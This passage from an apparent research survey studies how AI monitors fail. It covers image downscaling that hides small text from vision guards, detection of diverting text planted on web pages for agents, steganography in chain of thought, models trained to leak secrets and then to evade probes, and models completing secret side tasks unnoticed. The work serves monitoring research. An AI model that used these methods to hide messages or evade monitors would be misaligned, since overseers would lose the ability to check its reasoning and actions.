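PhantomLint and Prism both use images of a page to check what a reader can see. A monitor can also give such an image to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Software usually shrinks the image, cuts it into patches and converts the patches into vectors, so the model may miss small details that are visible on a screen.

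Some details are destroyed, like the differences in text described earlier, and only a new picture can restore them. Others stay in the model's vectors but don't affect its answer, so engineers can recover them from the same picture by training the model further or presenting the picture differently.

### From a screenshot to vectors

Suppose a screenshot measures 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and its letters are 12 pixels high. Vision-language models limit image size because every extra patch takes more computation, and here the limit forces the software to halve the width and height. The resized image measures 1,280 by 720 pixels, with a quarter as many pixels as the original and letters 6 pixels high.

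The simplest way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each square of four pixels with their average. If the left half of a square is black and the right half is white, the result is one mid-grey pixel. The mirror image of that square produces the same grey, so no later stage can determine which of the two it came from. On a page of text, the narrow gap between the "r" and the "n" in "modern" may fade until the word looks like "modem". Most software uses a more elaborate average but still replaces every four pixels with one.

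The software then cuts the image into patches, often 14 pixels on each side. A 6-pixel letter is less than half the height of a patch. The patches together still contain every pixel, but a cut may run through the middle of a letter.

Next, an image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a vector and passes information between patches. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. The language model receives this vector, called a visual token, alongside the vectors for the user's text. Each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the full-size screenshot would take about 4,600 of them and the halved one takes about 1,200.

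If each letter and the space around it take up 8 by 18 pixels in the original screenshot, a visual token covers about 5 letters. In the halved screenshot, a token covers about 22 letters, all of which the language model has to work out from one vector.

### New pixels or a finer grid?

A model that answers a question about an image wrongly often gets it right after someone crops and enlarges the relevant part. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the crop helps by restoring pixels that shrinking the image had removed, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

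They showed each model a usually shrunken image and asked a question about it. They kept the 2,753 cases in which the model answered wrongly at first but correctly once they added a crop from the original image. They then tried three simpler remedies: giving the model the relevant visual tokens again, hiding the background, and enlarging the relevant part of the shrunken image. Enlarging adds no information, but it spreads the same pixels over more visual tokens. In the halved screenshot, enlarging a crop fourfold in each direction would leave one or two letters per token, with each letter as blurred as before.

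The researchers counted a remedy only if it failed when applied to a random part of the image, which excluded most lucky guesses. If no simpler remedy worked, they classified the case as needing new pixels. The table shows the share of these cases, averaged over the models.

| Questions about | Image with 1/17 of its pixels | Image with 1/4 of its pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small objects in photos | 23% | 12% |
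| Fine details (ZoomBench) | 41% | 23% |
| Text in photos (TextVQA) | 50% | 23% |

Halving a screenshot's width and height, as in the right-hand column, leaves a quarter of its pixels. At that size, more than three quarters of the failures that zooming could fix could be fixed without new pixels. Even in the smallest images, enlarging the remaining pixels fixed 47% to 73% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% when Ge and colleagues enlarged a random part instead. The two Qwen models also gained 11 to 15 percentage points on the small-object questions when the first image was already full size, so the crop contained nothing new.

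Text cases needed new pixels more often than small-object cases did. When the researchers tried many degrees of enlargement on the smallest images, 27% to 35% of the text cases still needed new pixels, compared with 6% to 17% of the small-object cases. Enlarging text more than about fourfold in each direction didn't help further, and very large crops made the results worse.

All this assumes that the location of the relevant detail is known, because the models were given it. When they had to find it themselves in the smallest images, they covered the right area in only 19% to 62% of questions. A guard that checks a web page for a suspicious sentence isn't given the sentence's location, so it would have to enlarge the whole page piece by piece. That would use up the computation that shrinking the page was meant to save.

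In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) asked ten models 1,000 questions about images, then repeated each question with the image enlarged by a factor of 1.5 to 6 or placed on a larger white canvas. Neither change removed anything from the image. Llama-3.2-11B, an older model from Meta, at first got about half the questions wrong. It got 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version, and another 38.7% wrong at first but right in at least one other version. Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from a basic inability to reason about the question.

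That conclusion overrates the models. A model that guesses will eventually be right if it gets enough attempts, and the count of rescued answers doesn't correct for this. The changes also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On average, Llama kept only 67% of the answers it had originally got right.

Extending the canvas in one direction adds fewer visual tokens than extending it in both, but it caused models to lose more of their right answers. Mistral's Pixtral model kept 52% of its right answers when the canvas grew in one direction and 71% when it grew in both. Schild and de Melo attribute this to the way models encode positions, which works poorly on images with unusual proportions. Screenshots of entire web pages are often long and narrow, so a monitor that reads them whole may have the same problem.

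### Details smaller than a patch

*Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tested how well models perceive objects about as small as a patch. Models had to find the figure that matched a given one among slightly distorted copies, as the researchers shrank the figures from several times the size of a 14-pixel patch to roughly the size of one. Accuracy fell markedly as the figures approached or dropped below patch size. The researchers attribute the drop to the encoder, but smaller figures also contain fewer pixels, so either could be the cause.

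Their benchmark as a whole is now mainly of historical interest. Seven people averaged 96% on it, while the best model, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 50%.

An encoder does not have to discard the detail inside a patch. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels consists of 768 numbers, and the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B represents it with a vector of 1,152 numbers. Whether the vector preserves the detail depends on training. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much survives, using images of grids made up of white, red and blue squares. They trained a probe to read the colour of each square from the encoder's output.

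In a 32 by 32 grid, where each square filled exactly one patch, the probes made no mistakes on either Qwen3-VL-8B or InternVL3.5-8B. In a 64 by 64 grid, where each patch held four squares, they got 55% right for Qwen and 69% for InternVL, compared with 33% for guessing. The smaller squares were 8 pixels wide in the original images, slightly larger than a whole letter in the halved screenshot.

The position of a square also affected accuracy. The probes read squares well inside a patch more accurately than squares that touched or crossed its edge. Grids of 62 by 62 and 65 by 65, which don't line up with the patches, were therefore easier than 64 by 64, in which every square touches an edge. Each encoder also had weak areas that stayed in the same part of the image regardless of grid size or number of colours. A monitor may therefore read a small word in one place and miss it a few pixels away.

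A probe can prove that detail has survived but not that it was lost, because a better probe might find what the first one missed. The errors on the densest grids could therefore be due to lost information or to a probe too simple to extract it.

### Detail that never reaches the answer

Zhang and colleagues also asked complete models to write out the grids as rows of numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B got only about 35% of the squares right on 12 by 12 grids, barely better than guessing. Yet the probes had perfectly read grids with seven times as many squares from these models' encoders. Two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, got nearly every square right at 12 by 12 but only 64% and 84% at 20 by 20. Both were close to guessing at 32 by 32.

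The comparison between probe and model isn't quite fair. Each probe trained on 8,000 grids, while the models had no practice. The models also had to write a long list of numbers in order, and the two smaller ones may have lost their place, since they made more mistakes towards the right and the bottom of the grid. The probes also read the encoder's vectors before neighbouring patches were merged, so the merging may have destroyed some detail before it reached the language model.

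Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, avoided this last problem by examining vectors inside the language model, after the merging. They marked a shape in one picture and asked the model which of four shapes in a second picture matched it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some were familiar shapes such as stars and circles, and others were computer-generated squiggles with no name. The researchers also checked, without using the model's answer, which of the four shapes had vectors most similar to those of the marked one.

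| Model | Shapes | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Comparison of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Familiar | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The vectors contained enough information to match most of the squiggles, but the models used it poorly when answering. The figures in the last column are slightly high because they come from whichever layer did best. Step-by-step reasoning helped the smaller model with familiar shapes, since it could name the shape in each picture, such as a star, and match the names. It couldn't do this with squiggles, which have no names. The larger model did much worse after reasoning, apparently because it invented descriptions and then relied on them.

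Photographs gave a similar result. Qwen3-VL-8B matched parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, 65.3% of the time after reasoning, but only 47.9% of the time for parts without common names, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using single pictures so that it got no practice in matching. Its score rose from 29.0% to 62.8% when the names were random strings and to 86.0% when they were ordinary nouns such as "cup". After training on 1,000 examples of the matching task itself, the model matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.0% of simple mazes, a kind of shape it had never trained on, but only 62.8% of the most complex mazes. The encoder's input hadn't changed, so the failure was in how the model used that input.

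This probably matters less when a monitor reads ordinary words, whose letters all have names, than when it has to detect a slight change in a logo, a signature or the layout of a form. None of these studies tested a monitor on such a task.

### Do larger models help?

In the grid test, size made a large difference among OpenAI's models. On 12-by-12 grids, GPT-5-mini got 41.5% of the squares right, while GPT-5.2 was almost perfect. The larger InternVL3.5 model was not consistently better. The 38-billion-parameter version has a much larger encoder than the 14-billion-parameter version, and a probe could recover more information from it, but the larger model's written answers on the same grids were less accurate, at 39.6% against 46.2%.

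Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, published in October, examined the question more systematically. They tested 26 Qwen and InternVL models, whose language models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images. They also resized the images, from 224 pixels up to 8K, and fitted the results to a formula:

L = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

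L is the share of wrong answers, N the number of parameters in the language model and R the number of visual tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. A larger language model reduces the second term, and more visual tokens reduce the third. The constant e is the error that would remain if N and R grew without limit.

For the Qwen models, the typical value of β was 0.17, so doubling the number of visual tokens removes about 11% of the third term. The typical α was 0.59 where the researchers could estimate it, so doubling the size of the language model removes about 34% of the second term. How much either change improves accuracy also depends on how large each term was to begin with.

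InternVL's software cuts a picture into tiles and chooses their number mainly from the picture's proportions. Raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the number of tiles unchanged for 70% of questions. Sending such a model larger screenshots to help it read small print may therefore produce no more visual tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked each question across every model and image size within a series. In 30.7% of cases, average accuracy was below 20%. The researchers describe these questions as wrong at every size they tested, which is a little too strong because an average below 20% allows some right answers. In about a third of these cases, the model gave the right answer a clearly higher probability at the largest settings than at the smallest, but in 28% the probability clearly fell. On average, it rose by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 24 points for questions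 of medium difficulty.

The results for reading text were more encouraging. The estimated e for this skill was close to zero in most settings and never above 0.18, compared with 0.78 for reasoning about scenes in aerial photographs. These are extrapolations from open models, but they suggest that a larger guard with more visual tokens should get better at reading small text on a page. They don't show whether it would then draw the right conclusion from the text.

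### Can a visual guard point to its evidence?

A model can misread a picture and still answer correctly. When Kanade and Ganu examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers to visual puzzles, they found that the reasoning behind 29% of them contained a mistake about the picture. Such mistakes are easy to overlook in a guard because most evaluations score only the verdict.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, also scored the evidence. They studied web agents, AI systems that operate websites for a user, and text on a page meant to divert an agent from the user's instruction. They built 9,954 pairs, each with an instruction and a screenshot of a real website into which they had inserted text. The text conflicted with the instruction in 62% of the pairs and was harmless in the rest, though written and displayed in a similar style.

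Six general models, none of them a dedicated guard model, acted as guards. Each had to say whether the page contained diverting text, rate its suspicion from 0 to 100, quote the text and draw a box around it. The detection score in the table is average precision, which measures how well the suspicion ratings rank diverting pages above harmless ones. A guard with no skill would score 0.62. The next two columns cover only the diverting pages that the guard caught, and the last covers all diverting pages. A box counted as right if its overlap with the true box was more than 30% of the total area the two covered.

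| Model | Detection score | Right quote, if caught | Right box, if caught | Caught with right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 90.0% | 88.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 98.5% | 94.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 98.1% | 78.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 91.3% | 11.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 42.5% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 82.2% | 47.6% | 20.1% |

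Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout detected the text almost equally well, but Qwen both detected it and marked the right place nine times as often as Llama. A reviewer who used Llama's boxes to check its alarms would usually find nothing suspicious inside them and might dismiss a correct alarm.

However, Llama's quotes show that it had read the text. It quoted the right words on more than 90% of the pages it caught, but usually drew the box somewhere else. Gemma-3-27B had a more basic problem, quoting the wrong words more than half the time. It also raised false alarms on 48% of the harmless pages, mostly over ordinary website elements such as menus.

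Lee and Choi repaired some of the boxes without retraining the models. They asked each guard to transcribe the text inside its own box. If the transcription didn't match the quote, the guard searched for the quoted words again by choosing among numbered strips of the page, and a text-recognition program helped refine the result. Under a stricter standard of 50% overlap, Llama's share of correct boxes rose from 3.8% to 32.7%. The screenshot hadn't changed, so at least part of the missing information was already available. The repair can't help with text that the guard failed to flag.

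Even a guard that marks the right text may be reacting to its appearance. To test this, Lee and Choi replaced the diverting text with text that suited the user's instruction, in the same place and style. A guard that understood the words should then call the page harmless. Of the pages each model had caught before, GPT-5.6-luna now called 79.8% harmless, Qwen3-VL-32B 69.5% and Gemma-3-27B only 22.9%. Qwen drew the most accurate boxes of the six, yet it still flagged harmless text in almost a third of these cases.

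One weakness of the benchmark is that AI models wrote the instructions and the inserted text, and people checked only some of the labels. It also doesn't explain why guards miss diverting pages. GPT-5.6-luna, the best guard, missed more than a quarter of them, and its verdicts alone don't show whether the text was illegible in the image it received or legible but ignored.

Ge and colleagues' method could answer that, because Lee and Choi recorded exactly where each piece of text was. Researchers could take the pages that a guard missed and enlarge the text using only the pixels the guard had already received. If the guard then caught the text, cutting pages into smaller sections and enlarging them might be enough. If the guard caught it only in a crop from the original screenshot, it would need larger images.

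## Can a monitor detect a message hidden in ordinary-looking text?

Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Suppose a café owner and a supplier agree that "The café is open daily" means a delivery has arrived and "The café is open every day" means it hasn't. A monitor that checks the owner's notices receives every token correctly and identifies the sentence's ordinary meaning. But it can't determine that the choice of wording has a second meaning, because the agreement isn't in the text.

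Invisible characters are easier to deal with because the right software can display them, whereas a message hidden in ordinary-looking text gives the software nothing unusual to display. The difference between a notice with a hidden message and one without is still present in the monitor's input, but the monitor hasn't learned to recognize it, and training on ordinary notices would not teach it the code.

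In information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. If the supplier considers both wordings equally likely before reading the notice, p is ½ and the choice between them carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

Safety researchers worry about hidden messages partly because monitors look for signs of danger in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model might use innocent-looking text to pass a message to another reader or to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

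### Comparing a text with a reference

The classical way to detect steganography is to collect innocent text from the same source and check whether the suspect text deviates from it. In 1998 Christian Cachin defined the security of a hidden message by the size of that deviation:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of a text x among innocent texts, Q(x) is its probability among texts with hidden messages, and the sum runs over all possible texts. If the café owner used to write "daily" in 90% of notices and now writes it in 50%, D is about 0.53 bits, and an inspector with enough notices would detect the change. If the owner has always used the two wordings equally often and deliveries arrive half the time, D is zero, so no statistical test of the notices alone can find the message.

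Even obtaining the innocent sample is hard when an AI model wrote the text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that an auditor can't build a reference from a model's reasoning without first knowing which examples contain no hidden content, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute because style varies a lot between models and training methods.

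Sometimes an auditor does have a reference, such as the original version of a model that someone has since trained further. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to leak secrets changed its writing no more than ordinary further training does, so an auditor who compared the two versions would see a change either way.

Researchers often instead ask another model whether a text looks suspicious. This can miss a hidden message that looks normal or flag odd text that is harmless. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether these were a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code.

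### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what readers can do with a text instead of examining how it looks. A hidden message helps only those who can decode it, so an auditor can give two readers the same text and question, then compare how much the text improves their answers. The receiver is the suspected intended reader, and the sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. When the suspect text is a model's own reasoning, the model is both writer and receiver, because it uses the reasoning to produce its answer.

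The definition starts with the best average score that a reader can achieve without the text and with it:

U_V(Y | X) = sup E[u(Y, d[X])]

U_V(Y | X, Z) = sup E[u(Y, d[X, Z])]

X is the question and any other information both readers get. Z is the suspect text, and Y is the correct answer. A decoder, d, turns the available information into an answer, and V is the set of decoders a particular reader can use. The function u scores the reader's answer against the correct one, and E averages the score over many cases. The supremum, sup, is the score the best decoder in V can reach.

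The usable information in the text is the improvement it brings:

I_V(Z → Y) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

If I_rec is this improvement for the receiver and I_sen is the improvement for the sentinel, the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Suppose an inspector asks the supplier and a stranger whether the delivery has arrived, and scores a right answer as 100 and a wrong one as 0. Without the notice, both can only guess, so each averages 50. With the notice, the supplier scores 100 and the stranger still averages 50. The supplier's gain (I_rec) is 50 points, the stranger's gain (I_sen) is 0, and the gap is 50 points. If the notice had mentioned the delivery openly, both would have gained 50 points and the gap would be zero.

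Dividing the gap by I_rec gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is the share of the text's usefulness available only to the receiver. It is 1 for the coded notice and 0 for the open one.

This approach needs no sample of innocent text, and it can work even when D is zero. The size of the gap depends on how useful the message is, not how long it is, so a single bit can produce a large gap if an important decision depends on it. But the inspector has to ask a question that the hidden message helps answer. If the inspector asked about the café's prices, the supplier and the stranger would do equally well, and the inspector would find nothing.

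### Stronger codes and better monitors

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the measure responds to the strength of a code. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote out its reasoning on mathematics, general-knowledge and coin-flip problems. The researchers then enciphered a random share of the words with a simple letter substitution before showing them to the sentinel, while the receiver always saw the plain text. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all were. This result is reassuring about the formula, though the researchers had created the imbalance between sentinel and receiver themselves.

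A smaller sentinel with 3 billion parameters produced negative gaps when few words were enciphered. It was worse at the problems to begin with, so readable reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver. A gap can therefore reflect a difference in ability as well as a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

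In the second experiment, the models themselves had learned to use codewords while keeping track of a coin. One wrote normally, one had one codeword each for heads and tails, and one had two for each. The reasoning of the model with four codewords improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of the model that knew two of those codewords by 37, a gap of 15 points, or 0.29 when normalized. For the model that knew none of them, the normalized gap was 0.92.

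The number of unknown codewords doesn't fully explain these results. The gap was 0.70 when the receiver was the model with two codewords and the sentinel was the one that wrote normally, even though the sentinel was again missing two codewords. Perhaps a reader who knows part of a code can guess the rest from context. Sentinels also worked out the codewords more often when the researchers made them reason for longer about the text, and the gap shrank.

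However, a more capable monitor does not always do better. In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked sentinels to recover a secret described in that reasoning. The gap grew with the number of training examples, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may be better at decoding each other's ciphers, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have interfered.

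The size of the gap depended on the question. The letter cipher left digits unchanged, so sentinels could still use enciphered reasoning to solve mathematics problems, and the gap stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the question was whether the reasoning contained a remark about being tested, because the answer depended on the enciphered words.

The coded text in all of these experiments would have looked odd to a careful reader, but one further test used text that looked ordinary. A model learned to summarize loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In its dataset, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants were always accepted. The researchers penalized any mention of nationality, and the model learned to write negative summaries for one group and positive summaries for the other. Its decisions matched the biased ones about 90% of the time,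 compared with 70% for the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses.

The steganographic gap was not positive here, because the untrained model could predict the decisions from the tone of the summaries just as accurately. The summaries therefore weren't steganographic by this definition, but they still passed on an unstated prejudice. A low gap means that the monitor could use the information if it checked for the right thing, but the text may still be harmful. In the earlier study that inspired this test, much longer training eventually replaced the readable tone with a private code that produced a positive gap.

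The method also requires that the auditor be able to show the same text to both readers and collect their answers safely, which is usually possible with a model's reasoning. The message must affect the answers during the test, so the method would miss an instruction that the receiver acts on a month later. A model that recognizes the test could also deliberately answer badly to make the gap look smaller.

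### Looking for the secret inside the model

Another way to look for a hidden message is to use a probe, which reads a model's activations instead of its text. Westphal and colleagues published a test of this in June 2026. In their scenario, a bank runs an open model on its own computers to keep its data private, without knowing that someone has tampered with the model. The model reads a secret in its input and hides it in harmless-looking text that the bank later publishes.

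They trained five open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, to hide 32-bit secrets (enough for four typed characters) in this way. The models reproduced all 32 bits correctly in 38% to 62% of their texts. Their average score on six standard benchmarks fell by only 2.7 percentage points, so ordinary performance tests would be unlikely to reveal the tampering.

The researchers used probes to try to reconstruct the secret from the activations. Any model that has just read a secret holds some trace of it, so they looked for an unusually clear one. They repeated the test on each original model to find the range of results without tampering, and set the threshold so that the original would exceed it only 5% of the time. They counted a model as detected only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they examined.

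They used two kinds of probe. A ridge probe can pick up only linear patterns in the activations, while a small neural network can also pick up more complicated ones. The table shows how many of the five models each kind detected.

| Models and test | Ridge probe | Neural-network probe | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide secrets, varied prompts | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Also trained to avoid detection, varied prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
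| Also trained to avoid detection, narrow prompts | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At first, the ridge probe missed only Qwen3-14B and the neural network missed only Llama-3.1-8B, so together they caught every model. But flagging a model when either probe fires can raise the false-positive rate to up to 10%, since each test has a 5% rate of its own. That 5% also applies only to the original model, before any further training. An honest developer's further training might shift the activations too, so the false-positive rate for ordinary customized models could be different.

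After further training to avoid detection, neither probe flagged any of the models, even though that training had targeted only the ridge probe. The models also became better at their task, reproducing the whole secret in 58% to 79% of texts. The strict detection rule explains part of the probes' failure, because it flagged a model only if every layer exceeded the threshold. A rule that required only some layers to exceed it might have flagged more of the models, but with more false alarms.

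Detection returned when the researchers changed the prompts. They had argued mathematically that a model that hides a secret from probes must mix it with incidental features of the input, such as a request's phrasing. They therefore used requests that followed one template and differed only in topic. With less variation to mix it with, the secret became easier to find, and both probes detected all five models. The models still hid their secrets accurately in this test, so there were still secrets to detect.

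Narrow prompts may not be a lasting defence, because an attacker who knew about them could try to prepare for them too. The test also requires access to the model's activations, an original version to compare it with, and a reasonable guess about what kind of secret the model might leak.

### Hiding a message is easier than hiding a line of thought

The models in the June study copied a secret they had been given. A model trying to hide a plan from a monitor would have a harder task, because it would have to work out the plan in the same text that conceals it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three abilities that researchers often group together. Steganographic messaging hides known information in ordinary-looking text. Encoded reasoning works through a problem in a form that others can't read, without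 disguising it as ordinary text. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, working through a problem in text that appears to be about something else.

The researchers asked models to answer an ordinary question while hiding the steps of a small calculation in the answer. Another model rated how suspicious each answer looked. Eight models that received instructions and examples could often hide numbers they had been given, but practically none could hide a calculation both accurately and inconspicuously. They typically got the first few steps right and then guessed, probably because they had computed those steps internally and merely copied them into the text.

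When trained with rewards, Qwen3.6-35B learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging in about a hundred steps. But on steganographic reasoning, it still recorded only 69% of the values correctly after 760 steps, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Training on worked examples was more effective. The models learned steganographic reasoning in 6 of 11 combinations of model and task, but needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as for messaging. In the other five, they hadn't learned it when the researchers stopped, although two of those runs got only twice as much training as messaging had needed.

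*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing hidden reasoning with filler, meaningless text that gives a model extra computation before it answers. Every model did better with filler on every type of task, so the hidden text probably contributed little to the models' reasoning.

In one clear exception, Schulz and colleagues found that steganographic reasoning worked with every method of teaching it when the ordinary question was a packing puzzle, in which a model tries out many combinations of items. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any reasoning. In models trained on this puzzle, changing one hidden value partway through caused errors in later steps, which suggests that the models were using the hidden record.

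The puzzle probably makes hiding easier because the order in which a model tries combinations doesn't matter. In normal prose, the model has to find a suitable word and advance the hidden calculation at the same time. Schulz and colleagues warn that AI agents make many similarly arbitrary choices in their work, such as how to name variables in a program, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them.

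Model size also made a difference. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem, Qwen3.5-397B learned to use the hidden record within 30 steps, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B kept guessing. The researchers gave both models the code in advance, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. But they did not train the strongest commercial models, which may be able to learn more than the smaller models' failures suggest.

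### What has appeared without training to hide

Most of these results come from models that researchers deliberately taught or told to conceal something, but concealment can also arise as a side effect. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models developed hidden messages or encoded reasoning because researchers rewarded them for results and penalized text that a monitor flagged. A developer could create the same incentives by accident.

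Schulz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model (one that a company offers to users). They give three possible reasons: ordinary training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write in it, or the skill may be hard to learn. Except on the packing puzzle, their experiments support the third. Most of the public evidence on the first two comes from Anthropic.

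Anthropic tests for encoded reasoning by having a model paraphrase the reasoning text. If the exact wording carries hidden content, paraphrasing should destroy that content and make the answers worse. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes an early version of the test from 2025, which used 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from a preliminary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that paraphrasing did not reduce performance on mathematics problems.

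These negative results are useful, but they cover only mathematics. The February report extends the conclusion to the model's output in general, acknowledging that it does so "without direct evidence". Anwar and colleagues add that some codes survive paraphrasing. In the version of the test they describe, a second model also has to learn from the original and paraphrased reasoning, and it may never learn the first model's code. Either problem could cause the test to miss encoded reasoning. The test could also raise a false alarm if the paraphrase leaves out a legitimate step.

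The test also provides little evidence about short messages. A model that hid one bit in its reasoning for another reader would solve mathematics problems just as well after someone paraphrased that reasoning. In its February report, Anthropic considers it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could send complex plans to other copies of itself in this way, but this does not rule out simple signals.

Anthropic says it generally avoids rewarding models for making their reasoning look a particular way. But it disclosed in its April update that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the programs that calculate rewards in 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, the individual attempts at tasks from which a model learns. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate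 processes* reports that the error also affected Opus 4.6, whose risk report had cited the absence of such training as a reason for confidence. The critique argues that the error makes it much less certain that monitors can rely on the reasoning text, but it does not show that either model learned to hide anything.

Models are also gaining control over what they write. Mythos Preview completed a secret side task without being noticed by a monitor in about 3.8% of test cases with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling their own reasoning text and at completing such tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The result concerns a skill that steganography would need, but it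 is not an example of steganography, because a model can keep quiet about a task without encoding anything.

Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 evading oversight through long-term deception. This is reassuring about conduct that leaves visible traces, such as tampering with files or permissions, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden messages, because a monitor could read all of the text containing one without detecting it.

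## Do monitors share the blind spots of the models they watch?

A second monitor helps only if it catches something the first guard model misses. The two may fail on the same messages because they receive text in the same form, were trained on similar examples, or rely on the same document. The model they watch may share the weakness and make a mistake that neither monitor reports.

### What a second monitor can add

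*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) defines an observer by the inputs it can tell apart. A percept is whatever the observer perceives when it receives an input. Inputs that produce the same percept form a group, and these groups divide up all possible inputs. Mahran calls this division the observer's partition.

The observer receives only the percept, so inputs that produce the same percept always get the same verdict. Mahran extends this proof to several observers at once.

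Suppose a monitoring team has to distinguish four notices, a, b, c and d. Two announce that the café is open and two that it is shut, and one notice in each pair contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. A human reviewer reads the notices on a screen, and a simple program checks only whether a text contains Cyrillic letters.

| Notice | Text | Letters | What the reviewer sees | What the program reports |
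|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The café is open | all Latin | open | no Cyrillic |
| b | The café is open | one Cyrillic | open | Cyrillic |
| c | The café is shut | all Latin | shut | no Cyrillic |
| d | The café is shut | one Cyrillic | shut | Cyrillic |

The reviewer's partition is {a, b} and {c, d}, so the reviewer can't tell a from b or c from d. A second reviewer with the same eyesight and the same screen has the same partition, so adding one doesn't help. The program's partition is {a, c} and {b, d}, so it can tell a from b and c from d. Together, the reviewer and the program can distinguish all four notices.

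The program is a poor monitor on its own and can't determine whether the café is open, but it still adds more to the first reviewer than a second reviewer would. Mahran proves the general rule that a new monitor lets a group distinguish more inputs if and only if it distinguishes at least one pair that no existing member does.

The proof also applies to the monitored model. If the model can't distinguish two inputs, it can't respond to them differently, so nobody can use the difference between them to give it a hidden instruction. An attacker gains most when the model can distinguish inputs that its monitor can't.

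A different problem arises when the model and its monitor share a blind spot. If two inputs need different answers and the model can't tell them apart, it must get at least one wrong, and a monitor that also can't tell them apart can't detect the error. In Li's test with the pump manual, the extractor dropped the footer that contained the pressure limit. A guard that read only the same extracted text could not have determined that the manual gave a limit.

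An observer also can't find such a blind spot by examining itself. It gives the same report on both inputs when it receives them separately, so asking a guard model to list its blind spots won't reveal them. Finding one requires a second observer that can tell the two inputs apart.

Mahran's theory is exact about the differences an observer fails to perceive, but it has little bearing on those a monitor perceives but hasn't learned to act on. A program that copies its input can distinguish every text from every other without understanding any of them. Many guard models are similar in one respect, because a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes gives nearly every text its own sequence of tokens. If that sequence counts as the percept, such a guard has almost no blind spots by Mahran's definition, yet guards often fail on text that reaches them intact.

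Mahran's partitions also either separate two inputs or treat them as identical, whereas real monitors distinguish inputs by degree. A guard might give two versions of a message suspicion scores of 0.58 and 0.62. Whether it treats them differently depends on where its developers set the threshold, and a little noise in the scores could reverse the result. Mahran leaves open how far the proofs extend to such cases. Only experiments can show how often real monitors fail together.

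### Tokenizers, training and sources

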